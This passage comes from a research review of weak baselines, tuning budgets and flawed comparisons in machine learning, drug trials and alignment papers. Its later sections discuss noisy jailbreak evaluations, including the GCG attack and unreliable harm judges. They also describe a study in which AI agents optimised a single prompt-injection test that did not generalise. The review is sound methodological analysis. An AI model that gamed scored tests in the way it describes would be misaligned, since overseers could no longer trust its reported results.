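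Less blatant selection can also change which method wins. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 control datasets. The overall winner differed from that of the full collection in about 24% of the subsets with 12 datasets and about 15% of those with 20. For each of three methods, they could search for and find a subset of ordinary size in which it came first.

### When luck favours the baseline

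Comparing a new method with several baselines can have the opposite effect and hide a real gain. Suppose a researcher runs five equally good baselines on the test set and compares the new method with the highest score. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the highest will be about 1.7 points too high on average, so a new method that is really 1.5 points better than all five would, on average, seem slightly worse than the best of them.

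The bias is smaller when one baseline is clearly ahead, because that baseline would win regardless of luck. It is larger when the researcher picks a different winner for every benchmark, because the new method then has to beat a combination of baselines that nobody could have chosen in advance. The researcher can avoid both problems by choosing the strongest baseline on validation data and running it once on the test set. Reporting all five test scores is fine as long as the main comparison is with the baseline chosen beforehand.

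Podstawski's own comparison has this imbalance. On each of 24 tasks, Podstawski took the highest score that the original paper reported for any method using a language model, and compared it with the scores of four low-compute methods fixed by name. One of the four classifies documents by their words, then adjusts the answers using the links between documents. It trailed the best language-model score by a median of 2.3 points, and was ahead or within three points on 15 tasks. Some of the median gap may come from picking the best of several language-model methods on the test set, but many of the gaps on individual tasks were probably too large to explain that way.

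### Plotting performance against tuning budget

Researchers usually have the scores from all their tries, not just the best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed using them to draw a curve of the best validation score a method can be expected to reach after one try, two tries and so on. If the researcher picked the settings at random, this requires no new experiments. The formula applies the earlier reasoning to the observed scores instead of a normal distribution:

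expected best of *n* = Σ *v* × [P(V ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(V < *v*)ⁿ]

Here *v* runs over the observed scores, and P is the share of tries that scored at or below *v* (or strictly below it). Suppose four tries scored 60, 62, 64 and 66. The expected score of one try is 63. For two tries, the chances that the best score is 60, 62, 64 or 66 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best score is 64.25.

This estimate is a little low because the formula can count the same try twice. Averaging the better score over the six possible pairs of different tries gives 64.67. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one.

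Dodge and colleagues used their curves to compare two methods for judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten tries, while a neural network did better with more. After 50 tries each, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A paper that reported only those two scores would not show that logistic regression is the better choice for someone who can make only a few tries.

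The curves can also show how much effort went into a published comparison. A 2018 paper introduced a new model for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Dodge and colleagues estimated that someone would need about 20 tries to expect to match the new model's published accuracy, but only two to expect to match that of its simplest baseline. More tuning improved every model, and their ranking changed with the tuning budget.

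As with running costs, a win still counts if the winning method was tuned less. But giving both methods the same number of tries is not necessarily fair. In the sentiment experiment, one try took 39 seconds for the neural network and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression, so ten tries of the network took as long as 250 of logistic regression. The network also ran on a graphics processor, while logistic regression ran on an ordinary one. Earlier researchers may already have narrowed the range of sensible settings for a familiar method, and that effort is hard to count. Dodge and colleagues therefore focused on getting researchers to report what they did. Of the 50 papers they checked from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

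Finding out which method is best may take more tries than finding a good version of each. On control tasks, Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 tries, but that the ranking of methods took longer to settle.

The winner's validation score is also partly luck, which is another weakness of the curve. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that evaluations should measure how well the whole procedure, including tuning, performs on new questions at each budget. Their method starts with a shortlist of prompts and a separate set of questions. It repeatedly splits the questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the result. In tests on difficult exam questions with eleven open models, reporting the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the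 default.

### How tuning shrank the gains of new optimizers

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Most developers of language models have used one called AdamW. Papers on newer optimizers have typically claimed that these train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of AdamW's rivals. They defined the speed-up as the amount of training data AdamW needs to reach a given loss (a measure of error in predicting text), divided by the amount the rival needs.

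Many earlier papers had run AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that, for a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. This one change could therefore produce the entire gain that papers had claimed for new methods.

Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately to make the comparison fair, because even similar optimizers need different settings. The best value for weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and went through all the settings again until nothing improved. For larger models, they repeated the search only for settings whose best values changed with size. For the largest, with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated those values from the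 smaller models.

Against a tuned AdamW, no other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The speedup of the best ones, including Muon and SOAP, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. The SOAP paper was one of the few that tuned AdamW independently, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

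But too little tuning can also hide a real gain. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that studies disagreed mainly because researchers had no reliable way to choose settings for larger models. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with model size. With those rules, Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished as models grew if the rules were wrong. Wen and colleagues had confirmed their extrapolated settings with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. If the extrapolation suited Muon less well, their comparison understated Muon's advantage.

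Later work supports a real but moderate gain. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found an advantage of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but a version that holds the overall size of the weights constant was 20–30% faster than AdamW. The 2025 study had projected that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models of 8 to 72 billion parameters trained at NVIDIA, some of them on trillions of words and word fragments. They used very large batches of data, with which AdamW does poorly.

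The answer also depends on how much tuning a developer can do. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 settings for each optimizer on four small language and vision models, then calculates how far short of the best setting someone would fall after fewer tries.

| Settings tried | AdamW's expected shortfall | Muon's expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
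| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon loses more when the budget is small, at least within these ranges of settings, possibly because it has more settings to tune. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that methods with more settings naturally lose more under a fixed budget. With the best settings for each optimizer, Muon beat AdamW on all four models when both used the same amount of data. When both had the same amount of time, AdamW won on the two language models because each Muon step took much longer in the basic implementation that Akhtar and colleagues used.

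## How often do machine-learning papers use weak baselines?

Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers check the comparisons in a set of published papers from one field. McGreivy and Hakim made the most detailed count, reviewing papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow.

### Fluid equations

Numerical analysts have spent decades developing algorithms for these equations. Newer papers use neural networks to approximate the solutions faster, so their headline result is usually a speed-up over a conventional solver. McGreivy and Hakim checked each speed-up against two rules: the methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional solver must be efficient for that equation. The choice of solver matters because some are orders of magnitude faster than others. One paper used a two-dimensional code as its baseline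 for a one-dimensional problem.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers, all available by April 2023, that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a conventional one. Seventy-six claimed that the learned solver was better, four reported that it was worse, and two had similar or mixed results. McGreivy and Hakim then judged the main comparison in each of the 76 papers, normally the one in the abstract. Sixty (79%) had a weak baseline, two were doubtful and 14 (18%) were sound. Twenty-five of the 60 used an inefficient solver as the baseline, and the other 35 compared solvers at different accuracies. Three papers gave a result against a weak baseline in the abstract and one against a stronger baseline later in the paper.

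These verdicts depend on the judgement of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, though they counted a paper as satisfying a rule whenever they were unsure. They emailed every paper's authors. Fifteen replied, concerning 23 papers, and six of the replies disagreed with the verdict. The two changed six entries as a result.

Reading a paper can reveal that its baseline is weak but not how much difference a better one would make, so the researchers ran stronger conventional solvers on problems from ten of the papers. The table gives five of the results.

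| Equation | Published result for the learned solver | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (a network called the Fourier neural operator) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow (another network) | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Advection, the transport of a substance by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
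| Poisson's equation, used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger baseline beat the learned solver in seven of the ten cases and reduced its advantage in the other three. For at least three papers, McGreivy and Hakim timed only the conventional solver and took the network's time from the paper, so the two ran on different computers. In the Fourier neural operator comparison, this favoured the network, which ran on a graphics processor while the conventional solver ran on a laptop.

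The sample was mostly highly cited papers about simple shapes in one or two dimensions, where fast conventional methods are easiest to apply, so the same proportion might not hold for the other 66 papers.

McGreivy and Hakim also noticed that papers with sound comparisons tended to report smaller gains, which suggests that a more impressive result is more likely to rest on a weak baseline. In the 14 such papers, the main result was never a speed-up of more than about five times, while several of the 60 papers with weak baselines reported speed-ups of more than 10,000 times and one reported a million.

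This pattern arises partly because a speed-up is a ratio. If a network is twice as fast as the best solver, it is 200 times as fast as a solver that is 100 times slower than the best one. In nine of the ten re-runs, the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original one. A huge speed-up is therefore a good reason to check the baseline first, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless. The Fourier neural operator was still seven times faster than the stronger baseline.

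### Image search, recommendations and genes

Metric learning trains a network to give similar images similar numerical representations, so that a search with one photo of a car can find others of the same model. Papers on new methods often reported gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retrained 14 methods, old and new, with the same network. For each method, they tried 50 settings, picked the best one using validation data, and averaged ten runs with it.

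The large gains disappeared. On a set of bird photos, the first result with the contrastive loss was another bird of the same species 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the best newer method. The best newer methods were ahead by about four points on cars (85.5% to 81.8%) and three on online products (76.2% to 73.1%).

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only a small fraction of the image pairs in each batch. Later papers copied its numbers instead of rerunning the method. Some comparisons also gave the new method a better network. For example, a widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while the methods it was compared with had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on the bird images and GoogleNet scored 41.1%.

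Musgrave and colleagues did not retrain the more elaborate systems, such as those that combine several models or generate their own training examples. The papers on those systems relied on the same weak baselines, so the results cast doubt on their claims but don't refute them.

Researchers have run two audits of neural methods for recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. In one, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 relevant papers from leading conferences and could reproduce seven. Simple methods, such as a nearest-neighbour method that recommends whatever similar users liked, often beat six of the seven.

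*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) is a larger audit of 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Nearest-neighbour and similar methods outperformed the neural methods in eight of those 12 papers. When the team added simple statistical models, such as linear ones, only one neural method clearly beat every baseline, and only on one dataset.

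In the smaller audit, the best approach on one dataset of product ratings was to recommend the most popular items to everyone. This put the item a user had chosen among the top five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the paper's neural method. The paper had not included the popularity rule as a baseline.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 50 settings for each baseline that needed tuning, but they ran all except one of the neural methods with the settings from the original papers. Those papers had reported the settings as the best for the same data, which makes the comparison less unfair. Several had used the test set to choose how long to train, which would have inflated their results. More tuning might still have helped the neural methods. One of the strong linear baselines came out in 2019, after all the papers in the audit, so their authors could not have used it.

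The audit also found that papers reused weak baselines from earlier papers. Neural collaborative filtering, published in 2017, became the usual comparison for later neural methods, although simpler methods were often as good or better. Each new paper can then improve on the last without any of them matching the older methods.

In biology, several groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells. Some of these models are meant to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when a scientist switches particular genes on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, including two that earlier papers had used for comparison.

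One test was to predict the effect of changing two genes at once. The simplest serious baseline adds the effects of changing each gene alone, and all seven models had larger errors than this sum. Another test was to predict the effect of changing genes that had not been changed in the training data. None of the models that could make these predictions consistently beat a baseline that always predicts the average result from the training data.

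Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly used the models' default settings and limited training to three days, so they may have understated what the models can do. To reduce this risk, they asked the models' developers to check their code. One group sent a correction, but it made the group's model do worse, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues kept the original version.

Some of the baselines in the original papers were easy to beat. One was a model that was not designed to predict the effects of unseen changes. Another was a linear model that seems to have predicted no change for any new gene.

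*Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, supports the main result. On ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three established models. But the result may depend on the measure. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that the large models do better on some measures in more recent benchmarks, and treats the question as unsettled.

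### Language models

Reinforcement learning can make a language model better at mathematics by rewarding it for correct answers. In 2025, several papers reported surprising gains from much weaker training signals, including random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven of that year's popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the score each paper gave for its model before training with scores from the model's developers or from a standardised evaluation, and didn't run any models themselves.

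In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model could with a suitable prompt and correct reading of its answers. A model can lose many points by writing answers in an unexpected format or running into a length limit. Training may then teach it the format without improving its mathematics.

In one of the papers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 49% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, then gained 28.8 points after training with correct rewards and 21.4 after training with random ones. In a standardised evaluation, the same model had scored about 64% before training. Measured from that baseline, the gains would be only about 14 and 6 points.

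This calculation assumes that the scores after training were accurate, but they came from the same evaluation as the low starting score. If a better evaluation had added 15 points to both the starting and final scores, the gains would be unchanged. Someone would have to retest the trained models to find out, and Chandak and colleagues knew of no public copies. They showed that the papers had not established how large their gains were, but did not rule out that there were gains.

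More of the original claims held up in Podstawski's October 2026 study of language models that classify linked documents. Podstawski ran only the low-compute methods, with 50 tries each, and took the language models' scores from the original papers. Compared with the low-compute method that came closest overall, the language models did significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks that allowed a statistical test and significantly worse on one. On Reddit posts, they were ahead by about 11 points. The other nine differences could be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

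Podstawski also read released code and found a mistake that could make a baseline look far worse than it is. One program loaded the texts from Cora, a collection of scientific papers, in a different order from their labels. Its developers had reported an accuracy of about 29% for models that used only the text, and concluded that the links between papers were enough to classify them. Podstawski rebuilt this step and trained a simple text classifier, which scored 29.1% with the mismatched labels and 80.9% with the right ones. It isn't certain that the published result came from this code.

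### A comparison with drug trials

Medicine has a similar problem, because a company that pays for a trial can influence the choice of rival drug and its dose. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Two doctors judged which drug was favoured in the abstracts of 30 industry-funded trials, with the drug names and doses hidden. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of them. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

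Heres and colleagues then looked for reasons in the full reports. Studies in the 1990s had suggested that the best dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Some later trials allowed up to 12 mg, and rival companies consistently used higher doses than risperidone's manufacturer did. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Testing a comparison drug at a poor dose is much like running a baseline with bad settings. But Heres and colleagues called this part of their analysis speculative, since they had no proof that the doses changed the results.

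*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) provides a stronger test by comparing trials of the same combinations of drugs with different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Observable characteristics of the trials did not explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was important. Unequal doses may therefore matter less than unpublished trials.

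In medicine, most of these drugs have a company promoting them, so a drug that gets a poor dose in one trial gets a good one in another, and readers can see that the results conflict. An old machine-learning method rarely has anyone with a stake in making it look good. Errors in how it is tested will therefore tend to count against it in every paper, and readers may see a consistent record of progress.

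### How far the audits can be trusted

The audits differ in how they selected papers and in how much they ran again.

| Field | Papers or methods covered | What the auditors ran | What they took from the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations | All the speed comparisons they could find | Stronger solvers for ten papers | The comparisons in the other 66, and some networks' running times |
| Metric learning | 14 methods, mainly from recent conferences | Old and new methods | The size of the claimed gains |
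| Recommenders (larger audit) | Papers from six conferences, if the code worked | Neural methods and newly tuned baselines | Settings for all but one neural method |
| Gene activity | Seven deep-learning models | All seven models and simple baselines | Mostly default settings |
| Reinforcement learning | Seven papers popular on social media | Nothing | All the scores |
| Linked documents | Three studies with recoverable data splits | Four cheap baselines | The language models' scores |

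We can't estimate a rate for machine learning as a whole from these audits. That would require a random sample of papers from every field, but people usually audit a field because they already suspect a problem. For example, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues began with earlier reports of "phantom progress" in related areas. Audits may also be subject to publication bias, because a finding that a field's baselines are fine would attract less attention.

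The numbers also can't be averaged, because each audit counted something different. The 79% for fluid equations is the share of papers reporting a win whose main comparison was unfair. The 11 of 12 for recommenders is the share of reproducible methods that failed to beat the best of several baselines. A paper can make an unfair comparison and still have a better method, as the Fourier neural operator paper did. A method can also lose to the best baseline in an audit even though its paper made an honest comparison, if that baseline did not exist yet.

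Audits can also make unfair comparisons if auditors tune the old methods but not the new ones. The metric-learning audit is the most convincing on this point because Musgrave and colleagues tuned every method in the same way. Even so, a shared set-up can suit some methods better than others. FastAP, for example, did poorly in their main experiments but matched the other methods on the bird images with larger batches.

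The audits are better evidence about individual claims than about how common weak baselines are. They show that papers with weak baselines passed peer review at leading conferences in several unrelated fields, and that a better baseline alone sometimes reversed the main result.

### Why it happens

Researchers may choose weak baselines because they don't know the rival method well. McGreivy and Hakim think this partly explains the use of inefficient solvers, because even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation. It doesn't explain the 35 papers that failed only on equal accuracy very well, since running the same solver on a coarser grid takes little expertise. It doesn't fit metric learning well either, where the neglected baseline was a classic method from the researchers' own field.

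Long training times may also explain some weak baselines. One neural recommender took almost five days to train on a popular dataset of film ratings. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggest that such long training times tempt researchers to reuse published settings instead of tuning their baselines. That could explain why neural baselines were poorly tuned, but not why papers left out baselines that train quickly. One older method took four minutes to train and beat this recommender on every measure.

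Rewards for novelty could explain both omissions. Conferences favour new ideas and positive results, so researchers have little reason to spend time improving a baseline instead of their own method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues add that reviewers may criticise a paper for not using deep learning. This explanation is plausible, but the audits did not test it. One possible test is to compare journals that reward different things.

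There is more direct evidence that negative results go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim read 232 abstracts from their field that described experimental results. Of these, 220 had only positive results, 12 had mixed results, and none had only negative results.

They also examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a type of learned solver that specialists know to be slower than conventional ones. Only seven of the 60 (12%) compared the network's speed with a conventional solver's, and only five did so in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 (80%) put the comparison in the abstract. Part of this contrast comes from how the papers were selected, because a paper could join the group of 76 only if it compared speeds. But all 60 papers used a conventional solver to check the network's accuracy, so the researchers must have known how long it took.

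Weak baselines can look more common than they are when comparisons that find no gain go unpublished. Suppose 100 teams each develop a method that is exactly as good as the existing one. Forty use a weak baseline, find a gain and publish it. The other 60 use a strong baseline, find no gain and publish nothing. Every published paper then has a weak baseline, even though most of the teams made a fair comparison. The 79% for fluid equations may likewise overstate how often researchers in that field use weak baselines. But for someone reading a published claim of success, it is more relevant than the rate among all researchers.

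## How do alignment papers choose what to compare against?

A search found no audit of how alignment papers choose baselines. Ren and colleagues audited safety benchmarks, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits whether papers about AI's abilities tested outdated models, but neither covers which rival methods a paper included. Alignment therefore has no figure like the 79% for fluid equations. *LINEAGE* (2026), a benchmark for software that finds the baselines papers used, may make such a count easier.

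The closest evidence is a small pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026), which checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Four papers were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about safety testing, two about interpretability and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
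| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| States the remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. When a practice is absent from all *n* papers, the upper end of this type of interval is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or 27.8% for ten papers. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The pilot is weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, because only one person coded the papers and nobody has measured how often a second coder would agree. The test is also hard for a new paper to pass, since other teams can rarely replicate a result before publication. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is preparing a study of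 at least 30 papers with two coders.

None of the five practices concerns baselines. Navaie also scored eight papers on a separate rubric, which mentions "baselines aligned to claims" only as one of several conditions for full marks on one item. The pilot matters here mainly because outsiders found most of the weak baselines in the previous section by rerunning experiments. If few people do that in alignment, weak baselines there are less likely to be found.

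### Noise in safety tests

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that tests of jailbreaks and defences are often too noisy for a fair comparison. Commonly used datasets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Two defences tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Using the same prompts for both would usually reduce the noise.

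Small differences in set-up can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack, GCG, on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Among reasonable set-ups with a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without one. If a team copied the 85% from another paper and tested its own defence under the 71% set-up, a defence that did nothing would seem to lower the success rate by 14 percentage points.

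Errors by the judge can also bias the comparison. Most papers use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found that their verdicts differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did no better than chance, on average, on answers produced by attacks. Such errors inflate the measured success of an attack that tries hundreds of prompts, because each try is another chance for the judge to call a harmless answer harmful. They can also make a new defence look worse. One study found that judges wrongly flagged more answers from models with a defence called circuit breakers than from the baselines.

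Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Small datasets are cheap and can be enough when an effect is large, and image generation improved quickly despite flawed standard metrics. These are good reasons to think a field can progress despite noisy tests, but they don't help a reader decide whether one paper's ten-point gain is real.

### Four recent comparisons

The four papers below show how authors choose baselines in practice. They are examples and can't support a rate.

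In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) propose steering a model by using a sparse autoencoder to weaken activation features associated with the rejected answers in a set of AI-rated pairs. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steer the choice of words instead, using a second model to score possible next words only where the main model is unsure how to continue. The third paper is Irpan and colleagues' work on consistency training. The fourth is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's study of AI agents as alignment researchers (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026).

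| Paper | Prompt | Filter | Plain fine-tuning | Best rival of another kind | Stated tuning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Yes | No | The starting model was already fine-tuned | DPO | Several settings swept for the new method, "a limited sweep" for DPO |
| Hu and colleagues | Minimal template only | No | Developers' own chat models | Best of 4 or 8 answers | Equal running cost; default steering strength |
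| Irpan and colleagues | No | No | Yes | DPO | A range of learning rates for every method (jailbreak tests) |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Yes, for sycophancy | Human researchers' ideas | Up to 48 hours for agents, one version of each human idea |

All four papers compared their method with more than close variants of it, but most left out the alternatives that take the least effort. Only Wedgwood and colleagues tested an instruction, following earlier work that included AxBench, the subject of the next section. No paper tested a filter. That makes sense for Wedgwood and colleagues, whose main tests score the general quality of answers. It is a bigger gap for Hu and colleagues, because one of their three benchmarks consists of 330 harmful requests, which a filter could block. Filters and other guardrails are also the obvious alternatives to unlearning, as a later section explains.

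A paper can include the right baselines without giving them equal effort. These are the main results from Wedgwood and colleagues on two tests in which a language model grades the answers.

| Test and model | Untreated | Prompt | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 3.84 | 4.36 | 4.39 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 4.60 | 5.05 | 5.02 |
| MT-Bench, Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 3.88 | 5.52 | 4.86 |
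| AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 2B | 17.54 | 15.28 | 15.82 | 19.30 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B | 21.12 | 22.51 | 17.39 | 20.00 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen3 8B | 13.47 | 11.74 | 24.60 | 17.83 |

The team justified the new method's layers, strength and number of features with experiments on the two Gemma models, scored on MT-Bench by a cheaper judge. The new method roughly ties with DPO on those same models and that test. DPO clearly wins on Qwen3 8B, which was not part of those experiments. On AlpacaEval, the new method makes Gemma 2 9B slightly worse, and a prompt does best. One would expect this pattern if tuning had helped the new method on MT-Bench, though three models are too few to be sure. DPO also made both Gemma models worse on AlpacaEval, which may mean its settings were poor.

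Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve DPO, and they claim only that their method is "a competitive lightweight alternative". The compute times support this claim better than the scores do. For Qwen3 8B, DPO took nearly 12 hours on four GPUs, while preparing the new method took about a fifteenth of that time on one GPU.

Scoring candidates for every word takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary generation, so Hu and colleagues chose search methods that stay within the same compute limit. Steering about 20% of the words usually matched picking the best of eight answers, with roughly a quarter of the compute. They left out Nudging, which they call the closest work to theirs, because it relies on a second chat model whose quality and training compute are hard to match. They should still have included Nudging and reported its compute next to its score.

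Their comparison with fine-tuning is less informative. In the Qwen3 family, a steered base model often matched the chat model that the developer had trained from the same base. But the developer trained that chat model for many purposes, while the steering model learned from the scores of a Skywork reward model. Another Skywork model then graded the main results. A second evaluation with GPT-4o found similar trends among the steering and search methods. A closer baseline would fine-tune the base model directly on the same training data. Anyone who can steer an open model this way has the access needed to fine-tune it.

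Chen and colleagues have the best-tuned simple baseline of the four. They had AI agents search for ways to reduce sycophancy in a small model, then repeated the search with only plain fine-tuning allowed. Each search covered at least 150 methods. They scored each method by the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed.

| What the agents could use | Best score |
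|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, public data | 6.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training to match the output probabilities of a copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Even after a long search, plain fine-tuning recovered less than a quarter of the full gain, and adding one component raised that to 71%. The experiment had only one run per condition on one problem, but it is much better evidence that the extra components help than one run with default settings would be.

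*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many papers written by AI agents also use weak baselines. They compare mainly with older or easier methods and omit the most closely related one. These papers were on topics outside alignment.

### AI agents against 28 researchers

In Anthropic's study, Chen and colleagues asked whether AI agents could find training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For their headline comparison, they collected 30 ideas for seven of these failures from 28 researchers, each of whom had already written a paper on at least one of the ten. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

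| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Five agents per failure, running Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 people, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours per idea |
| Attempts per failure | Roughly 150 | About four |
| Feedback | A score after each attempt | None |
| Labour cost | About $4 an hour per agent | $150 an hour |

Which side had the larger budget depends on whether one counts money or attempts. At these rates, the human ideas for one failure cost up to about $5,100, while the agents cost at most $960 plus about 75 hours on a graphics processor. But the agents had around 35 times as many attempts. If both sides' ideas were equally good on average and equally variable, the best of 150 independent attempts would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. The agents' attempts were not independent,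 though, because each agent could see and build on what had worked so far.

The lack of feedback probably hurt the humans more than the number of attempts did. They described a method in writing, and the study team implemented it and trained it with three random seeds. The scoring was harsh on first drafts because it used the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. An idea scored zero if it didn't improve every benchmark or if it lowered general ability too much. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero. An agent in the same position could look at the scores and fix the problem. One human proposal described its training settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them.

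On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, or about one working day. If they worked at a steady pace, they had tried about 20 methods by then, and possibly more.

The study also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. This guards against methods that improve the scored benchmarks without changing the behaviour more broadly, as happened when agents optimised a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes). Their best method covered 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on that test, but scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection tests. In the main experiments, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The study then used the hidden benchmark as a validation set to choose which method to test further, and used Petri, an automated audit in which an AI auditor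 converses with the model, as the final test.

These checks support the claim that the agents' methods work. They give much weaker support to the claim that the methods are better than the humans' ideas, because that comparison uses the scores the agents were optimising, and a lead on those scores may not carry over to other tests. For deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 in the Petri audit, about the same as the winner's 5.7 (lower is safer, and the untrained model scored 7.5).

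The check on general ability was also loose, catching only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

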